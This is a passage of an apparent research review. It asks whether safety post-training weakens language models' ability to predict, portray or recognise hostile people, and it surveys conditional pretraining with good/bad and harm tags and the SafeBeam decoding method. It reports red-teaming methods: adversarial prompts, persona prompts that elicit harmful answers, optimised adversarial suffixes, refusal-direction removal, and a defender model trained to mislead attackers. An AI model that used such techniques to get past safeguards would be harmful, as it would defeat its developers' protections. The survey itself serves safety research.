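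However, the gap grew across four generations of the Qwen models, from 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even though the base models improved. Giving the model details about the participant, such as age, education and clinical diagnosis, made almost no difference to its predictions.

The two studies disagree about simple decisions. Binz and colleagues found that post-trained models predicted people less well in every domain, while Shapira and colleagues found that they did better on one-shot games and lotteries. Shapira and colleagues used correlation, which only measures whether predictions rise and fall with people's choices. The measure Binz and colleagues used also penalises overconfident predictions. Overconfidence does not fully explain the worse results, because post-trained models also picked the participant's actual choice less often. The studies share some of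 their data on economic games, so they are not fully independent where they agree.

Post-training does not have to make a model worse at predicting people. Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur, a model fine-tuned on data from human experiments, and it predicted people's responses better even in tasks it had not been trained on. The loss of accuracy therefore seems to depend on what post-training rewards.

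Outside researchers can't run the paired comparison on closed models because their developers don't release the base versions. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) provides some evidence on how well such models predict opponents. In its simulated nuclear crises, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.2 forecast each other's next moves on a numerical escalation scale, where nuclear posturing was 175 and a strategic nuclear threat was 850. Their average errors were 85 points for Claude, 97 for GPT-5.2 and 149 for Gemini. GPT-5.2 systematically underestimated aggression, by 43 points on average. A normative bias would produce errors in that direction, but nobody can tell whether post-training caused them without a base version to compare. The opponents were also language models rather than people.

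### Retaliation and spite in these games

None of these studies scored retaliation separately. Shapira and colleagues mention retaliation, reciprocity and reputation among the things that shape repeated play, but their correlations cover all decisions together. The base models' advantage could come mostly from better predictions of when a buyer stops trusting a seller.

Retaliation is also not always spiteful. Someone who rejects a low offer in bargaining may be holding out for a better one, and a player who defects after being betrayed may only want to avoid a second loss. None of the four games isolates the intrinsic motivation that defines spite, because an uncooperative move can also benefit the player in each of them.

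Changing a game's payoffs can separate a wish to hurt the other player from a wish to gain points. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) had language models respond to offers in the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split of 100 points and the other accepts or rejects it. Rejection normally leaves both with nothing, so a responder who rejects gives up points to hurt the proposer. In an altered version, the responder received 40 points for rejecting, which made it profitable to reject any offer below 40. Only one of the twelve models, the one trained to reason, moved its threshold to match the new payoffs. A model that rejects low offers may therefore be repeating a well-known experiment, in which case its choices reveal no motive.

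In a game about contributing to a common fund, eight of the same eleven models were close to people's average contribution in the first round, but none was close by the end. This resembles the first-round result of Shapira and colleagues, although playing is a different skill from predicting.

Another limit is that comparing models before and after post-training cannot isolate the effect of removing malice, because post-training also teaches a model to follow instructions, adopt a tone, refuse some requests and often solve mathematical problems.

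Kim, Street and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs*, studied one component of post-training, the refusal of harmful requests. They found the direction in the activations that separates harmful from harmless requests and removed it from three small post-trained models, which then stopped refusing. Scores on three benchmarks of reasoning about other minds did not change significantly, though they should have risen if safety refusals had been blocking that ability. However, the benchmarks were general and might miss a weakness that appears only in reasoning about hostile people. The intervention also left the rest of post-training in place, including any bias towards approved conduct.

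### Portraying villains

Simulation is a separate test from prediction. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked 18 versions of leading models to play fictional characters, 200 at each of four moral levels. They told the model it was an expert actor and described the character and the scene.

| Level | Type of character | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moral paragons, who are heroic and altruistic | 3.21 |
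| 2 | Flawed but good characters, who mean well | 3.14 |
| 3 | Egoists, who put their own interests first | 2.71 |
| 4 | Villains, who actively seek to harm others or cause chaos | 2.62 |

Language models acted as judges. They listed each point at which a portrayal was inconsistent with the character and rated its severity from 1 to 5. The score was

S = 5 − 0.5D − 0.1Dₘ + 0.15T,

where D is the sum of the ratings, Dₘ is the highest single rating and T is the number of turns the character spoke. For a character with ten turns and two inconsistencies, rated 3 and 2, the score is 5 − 2.5 − 0.3 + 1.5, or 3.7. The last term compensates for the extra chances to make mistakes in a long dialogue. It also means that a model that gives its villains shorter parts scores lower with the same mistakes.

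Scores fell consistently but modestly from paragons to villains. Each extra point of severity lowers the score by at least 0.5, so the total drop of 0.59 amounts to roughly one more minor inconsistency per character. Most of the drop, 0.43, was between the flawed but good characters and the egoists. Villains who want to do harm scored only 0.09 below egoists who merely want to get their way. This suggests that the models' main difficulty is with selfish and manipulative behaviour, and that malice adds little to it.

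GLM-4.6 scored highest at portraying villains, with 2.96, followed by a reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.1 with 2.82. Qwen3-Max scored lowest, with 2.33, and DeepSeek-V3 and Claude Opus 4.1 were also near the bottom. A model's general quality was a poor predictor of how well it portrayed villains. The reasoning version of Claude Opus 4.1 shared first place on a popular chatbot ranking but came fourteenth for villains. Letting models reason before answering did not help, and neither did switching the wording between "You are the character" and "You are playing the role".

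Yi and colleagues also averaged the penalties for characters with each trait. Among the negative traits of villains, hypocrisy (3.55), deceitfulness (3.54) and selfishness (3.52) had the highest penalties, while cruelty had 3.33. Yi and colleagues conclude that models fail most at traits that conflict with safety training, such as dishonesty. Some of their figures don't fit this explanation. Villains described as loyal had an average penalty of 3.74, although there were only 23 of them. Loyal paragons also had a higher average penalty than manipulative villains.

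In one scene, two scheming rulers meet outside a tower, and one tries to charm her way in. GLM-4.6 wrote a tense exchange of hints and provocations. Claude Opus 4.1's portrayal was poor because the rulers shouted insults, threatened each other and gave away secrets, and neither pursued a plan. A company that used such a model to rehearse for extortion would train its staff to expect an angry extortionist rather than a patient one.

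For adversary modelling, it also matters how and why characters make decisions. *RoleCDE* (2026), another study of role-playing, points out that the villain benchmark does not systematically examine this and mainly measures the quality of the portrayal.

### Unable or unwilling

A model that portrays villains badly may be unable to portray them well, or it may be able but unlikely to do so. Here, "unwilling" describes the second case and does not imply that the model makes a choice. An unable model needs more or better training data, while an unwilling one still has the knowledge in its network and needs different post-training.

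Yi and colleagues told the models to perform as actors, to separate unwillingness to play a villain from inability. This instruction can reduce open refusals, but a model may accept the role and still soften it. The study also did not test base models, so it cannot show that safety training caused the weak portrayals.

Jun, Choi and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents*. They had five openly available models play 211 characters, about half of them immoral. All five played the immoral characters less well. Whether a character was famous or newly invented made little difference, so a lack of information about particular villains does not fully explain the gap. When the researchers rewrote a moral character as an immoral one but kept the personal details, the score fell sharply. The drop was 22 points in one model, on a test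 where moral characters averaged 38.

They then compared two stages in the post-training of a single model, OLMo-3.1-32B. The first stage was supervised fine-tuning, and the second added direct preference optimisation. The gap between moral and immoral characters widened from 4.53 to 7.63 points. The change was clearest in fidelity to the character's description:

| Stage | Moral characters | Immoral characters |
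|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 15.88 | 13.44 |
| After preference training | 16.67 | 7.01 |

The model played moral characters slightly more faithfully after preference training and immoral ones about half as faithfully. It could have forgotten how villains behave, so Jun and colleagues tried to recover the ability without any further training. As the model generated each token, they computed its probabilities twice, once with the full description of the character and once with the immoral parts removed. They then exaggerated the difference:

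adjusted score = full + α(full − cleaned),

where "full" and "cleaned" are the logarithms of the two probabilities and α was 1. Suppose a deceitful reply has a probability of 5% under the full description and 1% under the cleaned one. The method multiplies the 5% by the ratio of the two, which is 5, and gives the reply a weight of 25% before rescaling.

With this change, fidelity to immoral characters rose from 6.39 to 14.38 in Qwen3-8B and from 15.78 to 24.38 in Mistral Small. The method adds no knowledge, so the models must already have had much of what they needed to portray these characters. Telling Qwen3-8B to stay in character raised its score for immoral characters much less and made its portrayals of moral characters worse. Even with the method, a safety classifier flagged fewer than 0.7% of the utterances as unsafe, which suggests that ordinary decoding also suppresses harmless portrayals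 of villainy.

Unwillingness does not explain the whole gap. In Qwen3-8B, the method closed the gap in fidelity but not in how human the characters seemed or how good the story was. In OLMo, a gap already existed before preference training. Jun and colleagues note that immoral characters involve more conflict and manipulation, which may be harder to write in any case. The researchers did not test a base model, which would be the natural way to find out how much of the remaining gap comes from post-training.

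The losses were largest for characters' goals and moral values, and small for traits such as extraversion. This is unfortunate for adversary modelling, because an extortionist's aims are more useful than their extraversion for predicting their next move.

Research on how models represent characters internally also suggests that they still represent villains after post-training. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, recorded the activations of three post-trained models as they played up to 275 roles. The main direction of variation ran from roles similar to the Assistant, such as consultant and reviewer, to roles unlike it, such as ghost and trickster. Pushing the activations away from the Assistant made the models more likely to fully adopt other roles. In the one model family with a base version available, the main directions were nearly identical before and after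 post-training.

Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training moves a model to the Assistant's region but ties it there only loosely. This fits the account of Marks and colleagues, in which the other characters remain available after the Assistant is selected. The loose tie also makes a model's unwillingness to give harmful answers a weak safeguard. Prompts that assign the model a different persona can elicit such answers, and some models drifted away from the Assistant in long conversations with distressed users.

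If an ability returns only when researchers alter the decoding or the activations, the model can't use it by default. That may be acceptable for simulation, which a company can switch on when needed, but not for prediction. The prompts that Shapira and colleagues tried did not restore the post-trained models to the base models' accuracy.

### Tracking what an attacker believes

A system in conversation with a hostile party also has to work out what that party knows. *Playing Along* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2026) studied conversations between two language models, in which an attacker sought private information and a defender had to protect it by misleading the attacker. In about two thirds of the test cases, the attacker already knew part of the information. The defender had to estimate from the conversation how much the attacker knew.

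Defenders did poorly at this even when instructed to reason about the attacker's beliefs. Qwen3-14B correctly estimated the attacker's prior knowledge in 36.0% of conversations, and two much stronger models, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4, also scored below 50%. Xiao and colleagues then trained Qwen3-14B with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for misleading the attacker, for correctly estimating the attacker's knowledge, or for both. The hard cases below are those in which the attacker had some prior knowledge.

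| Defender | Correct estimates of prior knowledge | Attackers misled in hard cases |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 36.0% | 13.2% |
| Rewarded for misleading | 49.0% | 34.4% |
| Rewarded for correct estimates | 53.3% | 40.6% |
| Rewarded for both | 58.7% | 42.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, no extra training | 48.9% | 34.4% |
| GPT-5.4, no extra training | 49.8% | 26.7% |

Prompting was not enough to produce this ability, but training on only 225 scenarios improved it considerably. Part of the original weakness was therefore lack of practice rather than reluctance to think about attackers. The study did not include a base model, so it cannot show whether earlier post-training had made the task harder.

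Rewarding the defender only for correctly estimating the attacker's beliefs tripled the rate at which it misled attackers in hard cases. Knowing more about an opponent's beliefs made it better at deceiving. Its instructions were to mislead the attacker both before and after training, so the result does not mean that it became more inclined to deceive. Xiao and colleagues did not test whether the trained defender also misleads ordinary users, which a developer would need to know to judge its disposition.

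The task covers only part of adversary modelling. The other party was always hostile, so the defender never had to recognise an attacker among honest users, and it had to estimate the attacker's knowledge but not their goals. Even this was much harder when attackers bluffed by pretending to know more than they did. Against them, the defender trained with both rewards estimated the attacker's knowledge correctly in only 28.7% of conversations, compared with 22.7% for the untrained model. Training directly against bluffing attackers did no better, at 25.3%. An agent facing a demand for 60 of 100 units has a similar problem, since it must judge whether the threat behind the demand is real.

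## Marking each sentence good or bad in pretraining

Deleting abusive text before training makes a model somewhat worse at recognising abuse. A developer can instead leave the text in and label it. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) put a control token before each sentence to mark it as good or bad. The model learns from both kinds of sentence, and the user then prompts it with the "good" token to get the good kind.

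*CTRL* (2019) had already trained a language model on text labelled by source or type, such as Wikipedia, horror stories or product reviews with a given rating, so that users could request text of that type by supplying the label. Korbak and colleagues applied the idea to undesirable text and found that labelling individual sentences worked substantially better than labelling whole documents.

### From a toxicity score to a tag

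A reward function R first gives every sentence a score. For toxicity, the researchers used Detoxify, a classifier trained on online comments, and set the reward to minus its estimated probability that the sentence is toxic. A sentence with an estimated probability of 95% has a reward of −0.95, and a bland one has a reward just below zero. The developer chooses a threshold. Sentences whose reward reaches it get the good token, and the rest get the bad token.

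The toxicity threshold corresponded to a probability of 0.00056, so a sentence counted as bad unless the classifier was almost certain it was harmless. The bad token probably covered a lot of mild text as well as the abuse.

Ordinary pretraining maximises the log probability of each document. Conditional training maximises the log probability of the document with its tags, where cᵢ is the tag of sentence xᵢ:

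log P(c₁, x₁, …, cₙ, xₙ) = Σᵢ [log P(cᵢ | everything earlier) + log P(xᵢ | cᵢ, everything earlier)].

The term for xᵢ trains the model to write a sentence that matches its tag. The term for cᵢ trains it to predict, from the text so far, whether the next sentence will be good or bad. The researchers left a random 1% of sentences untagged, which slightly improved the model's general ability.

To generate text, they gave the model the good token and let it continue. In the toxicity task, they then set the probability of both the good and bad tokens to zero, so the model could not insert a bad token itself.

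Korbak and colleagues compared this with four other ways of using the same scores:

- Filtering discards documents with a low average reward and repeats the rest until the model has seen the same number of tokens.
- Unlikelihood training keeps the bad sentences but trains the model to make their words less probable.
- Reward-weighted regression multiplies the influence of each sentence by exp(R/β), so that worse sentences count for less.
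- Advantage-weighted regression does the same with the difference between the reward and a learned estimate of it.

In the toxicity task, β was 1, so even a sentence that was certainly toxic kept 37% of its influence. This may be why reward weighting reduced toxicity only slightly.

### The experiment

The models had 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, and trained on 3.32 billion tokens. The three tasks were avoiding toxic text, avoiding personal information such as email addresses and phone numbers, and writing Python code that follows PEP8, the language's official style guide. Models for the first two tasks trained on 1.95 million documents from the Pile, and models for the third trained on 1.5 million Python files. Each combination of method and task had its own model, trained from scratch.

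They then sampled 4,096 texts from each model and scored them with Detoxify, as they had the training data. The average toxicity score was 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining and 0.0011 after conditional training, about a thirteenth as much. The score under conditional training was still falling when training ended. Because Detoxify both tagged the data and scored the output, the result shows that the model avoids what Detoxify detects, but the model may still produce abuse that Detoxify misses.

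Conditional training did little harm to general ability. The researchers measured how far each model's probabilities diverged from those of GPT-3, a far larger model, and conditional training offered the best combination of low toxicity and low divergence. It also slightly beat ordinary pretraining at predicting the last word of a passage. On code, however, filtering gave better style scores than conditional training, and the conditional model solved fewer programming problems than the ordinary one.

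The comparison with filtering is somewhat uneven, because filtering removed whole documents while the tags marked single sentences. Korbak (2024) calls this an unfortunate mismatch in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, a doctoral thesis that includes the study. More recent evidence also favours labels over deletion, though it concerns text quality rather than toxicity. In *Introspective X Training* (2026), models trained only on the best tier of data got worse once training passed about 10²¹ operations, apparently because they had exhausted that data, while models that saw lower tiers with quality labels kept improving.

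### Tagging from the start or only at the end

Korbak and colleagues also tested using the feedback methods only late in training, to imitate the usual practice of correcting a model's behaviour after pretraining. They took ordinary models that had completed half or nine tenths of their training and used the feedback methods for the remainder. Neither schedule matched conditional training from the start on any task. For personal information, the score (lower is better) was 0.0013 with conditional training throughout, 0.0018 with feedback for the last half and 0.0023 with feedback for the last tenth.

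A tenth of the training budget is a generous share, since the post-training that the researchers cite for comparison used between 0.1% and 1.6%. But the models that started late were also at a disadvantage, because they had not been trained on the two control tokens before, and their performance dropped noticeably for the first 100 million tokens after these were introduced. The researchers also tried reinforcement learning as a late correction but left it out because their results with it were not competitive. Reinforcement learning has since become a standard part of post-training, so the experiment is weak evidence of how tags would compare with current methods.

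### Ten rounds of adversarial prompts

Korbak and colleagues tested how each model reacts to provocation, which a low average score on free samples does not show. They had another language model, InstructGPT, write prompts meant to draw out offensive text. Each prompt's score was the average toxicity of 512 responses to it. They then showed InstructGPT some of the most successful prompts as examples and asked for more. They did this for ten rounds and repeated the whole procedure ten times for each model.

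After ten rounds, the conditional model's responses were still up to ten times less toxic than the ordinary model's. The most effective prompts against the ordinary model were plain insults, and its responses to them scored 0.96 on average. The most effective prompt against the conditional model was the start of a spoken insult, written with a quotation mark as in a novel, and it scored only 0.16.

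However, the average score rose with each round for every method and showed no sign of levelling off, so a more persistent attacker would have got further. Tags made abuse much rarer, but the model could still produce it, as one would expect of a model that has learned to write it.

### Why tags lose no information

Filtering and tagging both aim at a model that writes like the good part of the data. They differ in what else the network has to learn. By the ordinary rules of probability,

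P(sentence) = P(good) × P(sentence | good) + P(bad) × P(sentence | bad).

A filtered model learns only P(sentence | good). A conditional model learns both P(sentence | good) and P(sentence | bad), and it learns P(good) and P(bad) by predicting the tags. If it learns all four accurately, tagging preserves everything in the data, in the sense that we can calculate the probability an ordinary model would have given to any sentence. The same holds at each point in a document if every probability also depends on the text so far.

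The two conditional probabilities also amount to a detector. Suppose that 10% of sentences are bad, and that a certain threat has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ under the bad token and 10⁻¹² under the good one. (Any particular sentence is extremely improbable, because there are so many possible sentences.) Bayes' rule, which turns the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis into the probability of each hypothesis, gives

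P(bad | sentence) = (0.1 × 10⁻¹⁰) / (0.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ + 0.9 × 10⁻¹²) ≈ 0.92.

The model has never labelled a finished sentence, but its probabilities imply a 92% chance that this one is bad. A model trained on filtered data would also give the threat a probability of 10⁻¹², but it would have nothing to compare that with, so the threat would look like any other rare sentence, such as one about crystallography.

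The good token makes the threat about 11 times rarer than it is in the data as a whole, where its probability is the sum in the denominator, 1.09 × 10⁻¹¹. Korbak describes the general rule that a text's probability under the good token is proportional to its ordinary probability multiplied by the probability that it is good.

### From principle to use

The detector works only by comparing two sets of probabilities, which come from running the sentence through the network twice, once after each token. A model writing a reply under the good token doesn't make this comparison. It may have learned an internal shortcut to the same answer, but the argument doesn't guarantee that.

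The result also depends on how common bad sentences are. If they make up 1% of the text instead of 10%, the probability that the threat is bad falls from 0.92 to 0.50, and if they make up half, it rises to 0.99. An agent on an ordinary help desk and an agent in a dispute between enemies should therefore assume different rates of bad sentences. *CTRL* used Bayes' rule to trace sentences to their likely sources, and treated all sources as equally common because the true frequencies favoured the large sources too heavily. Trivial changes to a sentence also shifted its results. *CTRL* traced "Global warming is a lie" most strongly to a forum for unpopular opinions when the sentence ended with a full stop, and to a forum for simple explanations when it did not.

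Small errors also compound. If the threat is 20 tokens long, a hundredfold difference between the two probabilities is a factor of only about 1.26 per token. A network that underestimates that factor by a tenth at every token gets a ratio of about 12 instead of 100, and the probability that the sentence is bad drops from 0.92 to about 0.57.

Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) tested a detector of this kind in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*. They trained a small language model from scratch on online comments, with one special token at the start of toxic comments and another at the start of the rest. To classify a new comment, they ran it through the model after each token and chose the token that made the comment more probable. This method was 79.8% accurate, compared with 90.6% for an ordinary classifier trained on the same comments. But on the group of comments where each did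 worst, it was 61.4% accurate and the ordinary classifier was 53.3% accurate. Li, Kumar and Pathak think that a model that has to account for every word of a comment relies less on superficial cues. An adversary who avoids those cues might therefore fool it less easily, although 61.4% is not much better than guessing between two labels.

*GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020) found that such models classify text better, but predict it somewhat less well, if training also rewards them for getting the class right. Conditional training includes no such reward, but the detectors can be useful without it. Krause and colleagues used a tagged model to judge each candidate for the next token as a second, larger model was writing, and to steer that model away from toxic words. On a scale from 1 to 3, human raters put the larger model's toxicity at 1.45 on its own and below 1.2 with the detector,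 whether or not the detector had been trained with the reward. So a well-behaved system can make use of a model's knowledge of toxic text, provided that somebody builds the comparison into the system.

### When tags replace inference

A model that reads a tag has less reason to infer the same information from the text. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), who developed a later form of conditional training, make this point in *Steerable by Design* with a sum like the earlier one over types of author. A model that receives a text's source as an input can drop the factor for inferring that source. They count this as an advantage because an attacker can then no longer change the model's behaviour by writing in a certain style. In adversary modelling, however, the dropped factor represents recognising the adversary from the text.

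In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) found a drawback of this kind. They generated sequences of symbols from an artificial grammar with five hidden settings, each with two options. They trained some models without labels and others with labels for some or all of the settings on half of the training sequences. In the test, every model had to complete a sequence grammatically without labels.

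| Labels in training | Correct after 5 symbols | Correct after 10 symbols | Correct after 25 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 82% |
| Three settings | 7% | 88% | 88% |
| All five settings | 0% | 74% | 83% |

When prompts had only five symbols, the models trained with three or five labels almost always failed, and linear classifiers did about as well as chance at reading the hidden settings from their activations. These models caught up when prompts were longer. If hostility behaves like a hidden setting, a model trained with tags might recognise an adversary late in a conversation but miss the signs in an opening message.

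The effect may be smaller in the models of Korbak and colleagues because their conditional objective includes predicting the tags, whereas Higuchi and colleagues did not train their models to predict the labels. At nearly every sentence boundary, the network is trained to predict from the earlier text whether the next sentence will be bad. This prediction might be the most useful thing the method teaches about hostile people, since the probability of a bad sentence can rise before anyone has said anything abusive. Korbak and colleagues blocked the tokens that would have expressed the prediction and did not report how accurate it was.

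### What the GLUE scores show

The closest thing to a test of understanding in the study is GLUE, a collection of tasks in which a model classifies or compares short texts. Korbak and colleagues used eight of them. For each, they attached a new output layer to the pretrained network and trained both on labelled examples. The sentiment task asks whether a sentence is favourable or unfavourable. These are the results for the models from the toxicity task, with a network that had no pretraining at all for comparison:

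| Pretraining | Average of eight tasks | Sentiment task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.1 | 89.0 |
| Conditional | 71.4 | 88.5 |
| Filtering | 71.0 | 87.2 |
| Unlikelihood | 68.8 | 81.9 |
| Advantage-weighted | 66.0 | 87.4 |
| Reward-weighted | 58.2 | 84.8 |
| None | 53.4 | 79.9 |

Ordinary pretraining improved the average score by 18.7 points over the untrained network, and conditional training improved it by 18.0. The 0.7-point difference is no larger than the variation between repeated runs, so the tags did not damage what the network learned about language in general.

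On the sentiment task, which is the closest to recognising hostility, the unlikelihood model scored only two points higher than a network without pretraining. The same model resisted adversarial prompts best. Training a network to make toxic words improbable seems to have kept it from learning much of what it would otherwise have learned about negative language. Conditional training avoided this problem.

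But the GLUE scores cannot show that tagging preserves recognition of hostile people better than deletion does, because none of the eight tasks involves threats, deceit or abuse. The filtered model was only 0.4 points behind the conditional one on average, and ahead on five of the eight tasks. Longpre and colleagues found that strict filtering clearly lowers recognition of difficult hate speech, and a similar loss in the filtered model would probably not have shown up in its GLUE scores.

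The test also does not measure how the model behaves in default mode. Training on labelled examples adjusts the entire network and can bring out knowledge that the model does not use when it writes. A good score shows that the model has knowledge that further training can build on, for example to make a fraud filter. An assistant running under the good token might still miss a fraud in the middle of a conversation.

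### Predicting hostile people under the good token

The study did not measure whether a model sampling under the good token can still recognise or predict hostile conduct. There is reason to doubt that it can predict such conduct by simply continuing the text. Suppose that a victim has just refused an extortionist, and that in the training data the next sentence is bad 70% of the time. Threats make up 80% of the bad sentences at that point and 5% of the good ones. The extortionist will then make a threat with a probability of

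0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.575.

The model puts the probability at 0.05 when given the good token. It has learned every number needed for the right answer, but the token conditions its prediction on the next sentence being harmless. In the earlier bargaining problem, an agent that put the chance of a spiteful opponent at 0.05 refused an offer it should have accepted.

On the adversarial prompts, a model that almost never continues an insult with abuse behaves well as an assistant but predicts the speaker inaccurately, because in real text more abuse often follows an insult. Shapira and colleagues found a similar error in post-trained models, which predicted that people would behave more acceptably than they did. Here the cause is easier to find and reverse, since removing the token restores the wider range of predictions.

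A model can also predict hostility by describing it. "He will probably threaten to publish the photographs" is a calm sentence that a toxicity classifier might well pass, and novels and court reports contain many like it. Because each sentence is tagged separately, a cruel character's outbursts can be tagged bad while the narrator's account of his motives is tagged good. The good token may therefore suppress simulation of hostile people much more than description of them. Models with 124 million parameters are too small for a fair test, because they can hardly answer questions about what somebody will do. Researchers could ask a larger model what a hostile person will do next, with and without the good token, and compare both sets of answers with what the person actually did.

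A developer could also run the model without any token. It would then predict both good and bad text, but its own replies could also be either, and it would have had little training in this mode because only 1% of sentences are left untagged. It would be safer to generate replies with the good token and make predictions without it, in a separate pass whose output the user never sees. The system would have to run that second pass for every message, because any message could come from an adversary. Simulating an adversary is simpler, because the company in the extortion exercise could deliberately request the bad token, but anyone else who managed to insert that token could also produce malicious text.

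### Hostility that the classifier calls good

The tags distinguish good sentences from bad only as well as the classifier does. Detoxify, like other toxicity filters, responds to wording, and it judged each sentence separately, so polite lies and veiled threats would mostly get the good token. The model still learns from these sentences, but generating text with the good token doesn't suppress them and even makes them slightly more common. If 10% of sentences are tagged bad and polite manipulation is always tagged good, sampling only good sentences raises polite manipulation's share of the text by a ninth.

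The toxicity result therefore carries over to malice only if a developer has a scorer for malice. That scorer would need to see the surrounding conversation, and perhaps its outcome, because malice depends on motive, which a single sentence rarely reveals. The conditional objective allows this because it accepts any tag from any source. With accurate tags for manipulation or vengefulness, the same training would teach a model how manipulative or vengeful people write and when to expect such writing.

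## Harm tags, their timing, and a control channel separate from the text

Conditional training teaches a network to predict whether the next sentence will be bad, but Korbak and colleagues blocked the tokens that would have expressed this prediction. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) used such a prediction to steer a model as it writes.

The researchers trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on text scored for harm from 0 (safe) to 5. A language model and a smaller classifier each scored the text, and the researchers used the higher score. They inserted a special token, the harm tag, at random positions in every unsafe text, about once every 20 tokens. Safe text never contained the tag.

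The network learns to predict the tag like any other token, so the tag's probability works as a forecast:

P(tag comes next | text so far) ≈ 0.05 × P(text is harmful | text so far).

If the model gives the tag a 3% probability, for example, that corresponds to a 60% chance that the text is harmful. The model makes this forecast in default mode, whereas Korbak and colleagues' models needed a good token in the prompt.

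### Steering by the forecast

SafeBeam, the decoding method of Maini and colleagues, modifies beam search, which builds several continuations in parallel and keeps the most probable ones. At each step, SafeBeam extends every continuation with several possible tokens and computes the probability that the harm tag would follow each one. It discards the half of the extended continuations with the highest tag probabilities, then keeps the most probable of the rest.

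Suppose a letter begins "If you don't pay by Friday" and SafeBeam will keep one of four candidates. Their probabilities are 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and their tag probabilities are 3%, 0.2%, 2% and 0.1%. Ordinary beam search would keep the first. SafeBeam discards the first and third, and keeps the second.

SafeBeam has no threshold for harm. It keeps the least harmful half of the candidates, even when all are harmless or all are harmful. It therefore only needs to rank them correctly, whereas a developer using the tag as an alarm would need accurate probabilities.

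The way tags are inserted into the training text makes accuracy harder to achieve. If a harmful text has tags at 5% of positions, the chance that its first 100 tokens include none is only 0.6% (0.95¹⁰⁰). An ideal predictor would therefore treat a long stretch without tags as strong evidence of safety. If the wording alone made harm 90% likely, the missing tags would lower the estimate to about 5%. Real conversations contain no tags, so an alarm might fail in the long exchanges where a swindler builds trust. The error matters less for SafeBeam, because it affects all candidates about equally. Maini and colleagues also included some tagged answers in post-training, which may reduce the error.

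*Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (2026) notes that many other methods that steer a model during generation rely on a separate classifier or probe. *ForeSight* (2026) trains a predictor that uses the network's internal state after the first token of an answer to estimate whether the whole answer will be harmful. Such predictors assess what the model is about to write, so a developer who wants to recognise a hostile user would have to test them on the user's messages.

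### The tag's share of the effect

Maini and colleagues also had a language model rewrite moderately harmful training text (scores 1 to 3) to explain the risks. The model turned the worst text (scores 4 and 5) into dialogues in which an assistant refuses requests involving topics such as harassment, fraud and deception. It then turned those dialogues into articles on ethics.

The main measure was the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model carries out. This measures compliance with a malicious user, so a model could do badly on it by being too obliging, without being malicious itself.

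| Training and decoding | Base model | After safety post-training | After further training on mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard pretraining | 44.1% | 1.6% | 38.8% |
| Safety pretraining | 28.8% | 0.7% | 23.0% |
| Safety pretraining with SafeBeam | 11.6% | 0.0% | 8.3% |

Post-training made all the models look safe, but further training on school mathematics problems undid much of that. Under ordinary decoding, the rate for Maini and colleagues' own models rose from 0.7% to 23.0%, which is hard to reconcile with their description of the increase as marginal.

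They also added the data changes one at a time and measured attack success after the mathematics training. Training on only the safest text raised attack success from 38.8% to 43.8%. Adding the rewritten text then lowered it to 33.6%, the refusal dialogues to 25.1% and the articles on ethics to 23.0%. (The last figure is from the paper's charts; its text gives 20.0%.) The increase from filtering is further evidence that deleting harmful text can leave a model less able to deal with it.

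The changes to the data therefore account for about 16 points of the total reduction, and SafeBeam for about 15. SafeBeam cannot work without the tag, but its 15 points don't isolate the tag's effect, because beam search favours probable text, which may itself change how often a model complies. An ordinary beam search would have been a useful control. The ablations also don't measure the effect of tagging under normal sampling.

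Attack success was about 8% when the model saw the tag in pretraining and about 30% when it saw the tag only in fine-tuning. Maini and colleagues conclude that tagging has to start in pretraining. However, the model tagged only in fine-tuning had standard pretraining, so it also lacked the rewritten text and the refusals. If those lowered attack success by the same 16 points here, early tagging would explain only about 6 of the 22 points between the two models.

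Rewriting harmful text can remove information that is useful for modelling adversaries, and none of these figures measure that loss. One example in the paper is a web page on a postcard of a lynching in Duluth, Minnesota, which mentions that such postcards were popular souvenirs. In the rewritten version, a parent tells a child that people did "very hurtful things" because of racism and a lack of understanding. The printed excerpt leaves out the souvenirs, the detail that best shows that people enjoyed the cruelty. A model that learned about malice from such rewrites might expect hostile people to be ignorant rather than spiteful.

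### When to introduce the tag

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, varied the starting point. Their models, of the same size, trained on 600 billion tokens. Each saw only safe text at first, and the tags, rewritten text and refusals began after 0%, 20% or 60% of training. A fourth model saw only safe text throughout, which the table would call a start at 100%. These start times gave the lowest attack success:

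| Test | Ordinary sampling | SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After post-training | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After further training on mathematics | 20% | 0% |
| Against adversarial suffixes | No clear difference | 20% or 60% |

The suffixes are strings of tokens that an algorithm optimises separately for each model to make it comply. Under ordinary sampling, the base model trained only on safe text was the least safe of the four, consistent with the filtering result of Maini and colleagues.

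Sam and colleagues suggest that SafeBeam needs a reliable association between the tag and harmful text, which strengthens the longer a model trains on it. For ordinary sampling, they suggest a model learns more from the interventions once it has a basic grasp of language. They did not test either explanation. Models that started the interventions later also saw fewer tags and refusals, so timing and quantity varied together. Quantity alone can't explain the results for ordinary sampling, since the safest models were those with intermediate start times.

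Over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, changed little. With ordinary sampling, models that started at 0% or 20% complied with harmless requests slightly more often than the others. With SafeBeam, models that started early refused somewhat more often, but more of their remaining answers were helpful.

### Telling harmful text from harmless text

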